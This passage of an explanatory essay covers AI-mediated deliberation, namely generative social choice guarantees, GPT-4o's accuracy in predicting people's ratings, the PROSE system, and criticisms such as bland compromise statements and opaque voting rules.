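The proof starts with the first of those 20 people to receive a statement. All 20 were still waiting at that point, so the process could have chosen the statement they all rate 5 or more. Everyone who received the statement it chose, including this person, must have rated that statement at least 5.

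Under this guarantee, if 40 people share a view, up to 19 of them can still end up with a statement they rate lower. The guarantee does not cover a view held by only 15 people unless the list is longer. The proof also assumes that the language model can perfectly predict every person's rating of every statement and can find the best of all possible statements.

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions on 100 US residents who had answered questions about abortion and rated five example statements. GPT-4o saw a person's answers and four of their ratings, then predicted the fifth. Its average error was 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When a person had rated two statements differently, GPT-4o put them in the right order 87.4% of the time. This is far above what personal scorers achieved on disputed chatbot answers, but it is probably easier to predict someone's view of a statement on abortion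 than which of two competent answers they will prefer.

The researchers then generated five statements from these people's answers and showed them to 100 new participants. They matched each statement to 20 people, and 84 of the 100 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the answers in one prompt and asked for five representative statements, did only slightly worse on this measure, with 78.

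The new process did somewhat better than the single prompt on a check related to the guarantee. The researchers looked for groups whose members would all have been better represented, by the guarantee's definition, by a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five people for the new process and nine for the single prompt. A group of twenty would have broken the guarantee, but the check covered only ten statements rather than every possible one.

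### When the predictions are wrong

The 2025 sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, shows how much of the guarantee holds when the model makes mistakes. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words, so that a view held by nine people in ten gets nine-tenths of the words.

Suppose every predicted rating is within β points of the true one, and the generator's choice of statement can lose up to another δ points. A large enough group can then no longer all rate some other statement at least θ while all rating their own below

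θ − (2β + δ)

If predictions can be off by one point and the generator adds no error, the guarantee is two points weaker. If the generator misses the most popular statement and finds one with only 80% as many supporters, a group has to be 25% larger to have a claim (for example, 25 people instead of 20). The researchers prove that no method using such predictions can improve on 2β + δ in the worst case.

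The model's errors matter most to people with unusual views. The formula uses the largest error, and errors for a few people could be much larger than the average of 0.93. The abortion test can't show how large, because GPT-4o wrote the example statements to appeal to many people. If the model treats someone with a rare combination of beliefs as a typical conservative or liberal, it may assign them a statement they reject.

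The Habermas Machine has some protection against this because participants vote on real statements. They can reject a bad draft even if the model wrongly predicted that they would like it, though a wrong prediction can still keep a good draft from reaching them. Fish and colleagues recommend a similar check when the stakes are high. Participants vote on the generated list alongside statements that other participants wrote, and the list is adopted only if the votes on those statements don't show that it breaks the guarantee.

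Boehmer and colleagues had no such votes. They tested their system, PROSE, on patients' drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. On the suggestions, its lists averaged 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a single prompt. GPT-4o produced both these ratings and the predictions used within PROSE, but with different instructions. The ratings and predictions correlated only weakly, which makes the test more independent but also suggests that at least one of them is a poor guide to what people think.

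### Bland compromises and thin opinions

A system that maximises agreement may remove whatever people disagree about. Bakker and colleagues give a randomly chosen example about speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits, another wanted some 30 mph limits reduced, and the third was mostly content. The resulting statement calls the current limits appropriate and recommends stricter enforcement and more education about fast driving. It is easy to accept, but it leaves out the reductions that two of the three participants wanted.

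Critics also question whether deliberation should aim at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself doesn't say it should. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by Tessler and others, replies that a statement can also describe where a group disagrees, and that participants can still reject it. This answers part of the objection, but a preference model trained on agreement will score such a statement above a vague one only if people agree with it more.

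Fish and colleagues try to prevent vague statements by asking participants to rate how well a statement captures their own viewpoint. An inoffensive statement that leaves out most of a participant's viewpoint should get a low rating. This approach works better with several statements than with one, because nobody has to share a statement with their opponents.

A short opinion also conveys little of what someone values. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote 65 words on average. In the abortion survey, people took a median of 26 minutes and wrote between 124 and 1,324 words, which gives a model much more information but takes each person more time and effort. Critiques can add some of the missing detail, but they can't replace what people learn about each other in person, a loss that Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications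 of the ACM, accepts their statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

Somebody also has to choose the voting rule. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the aggregation method, the training data and the optimisation target all build in a view of what deliberation is for. In the high-street example, the rule decides whether the street closes all week or only at weekends. Publishing the rule in advance would at least let participants object to it, and a written rule is easier to inspect than a human mediator's judgement. But the preference model's predictions, which decide which drafts participants vote on, are harder to inspect than the rule.

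Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study of how information about AI-run deliberation affects participation, and concludes that certain groups may be much less willing to accept it. If these groups stay away, neither a voting rule nor a representation guarantee can account for their views.

Public bodies already use simpler systems of this kind. Boehmer and colleagues note that Taiwan and Australia have used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, in national policymaking. Polis finds popular statements by collecting real votes, so it needs no predictions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* says there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models perform in deliberation.

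Participants still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save a great deal of time, but if the representatives also voted, participants would have to check the final statement themselves to find out whether their votes had been predicted correctly.
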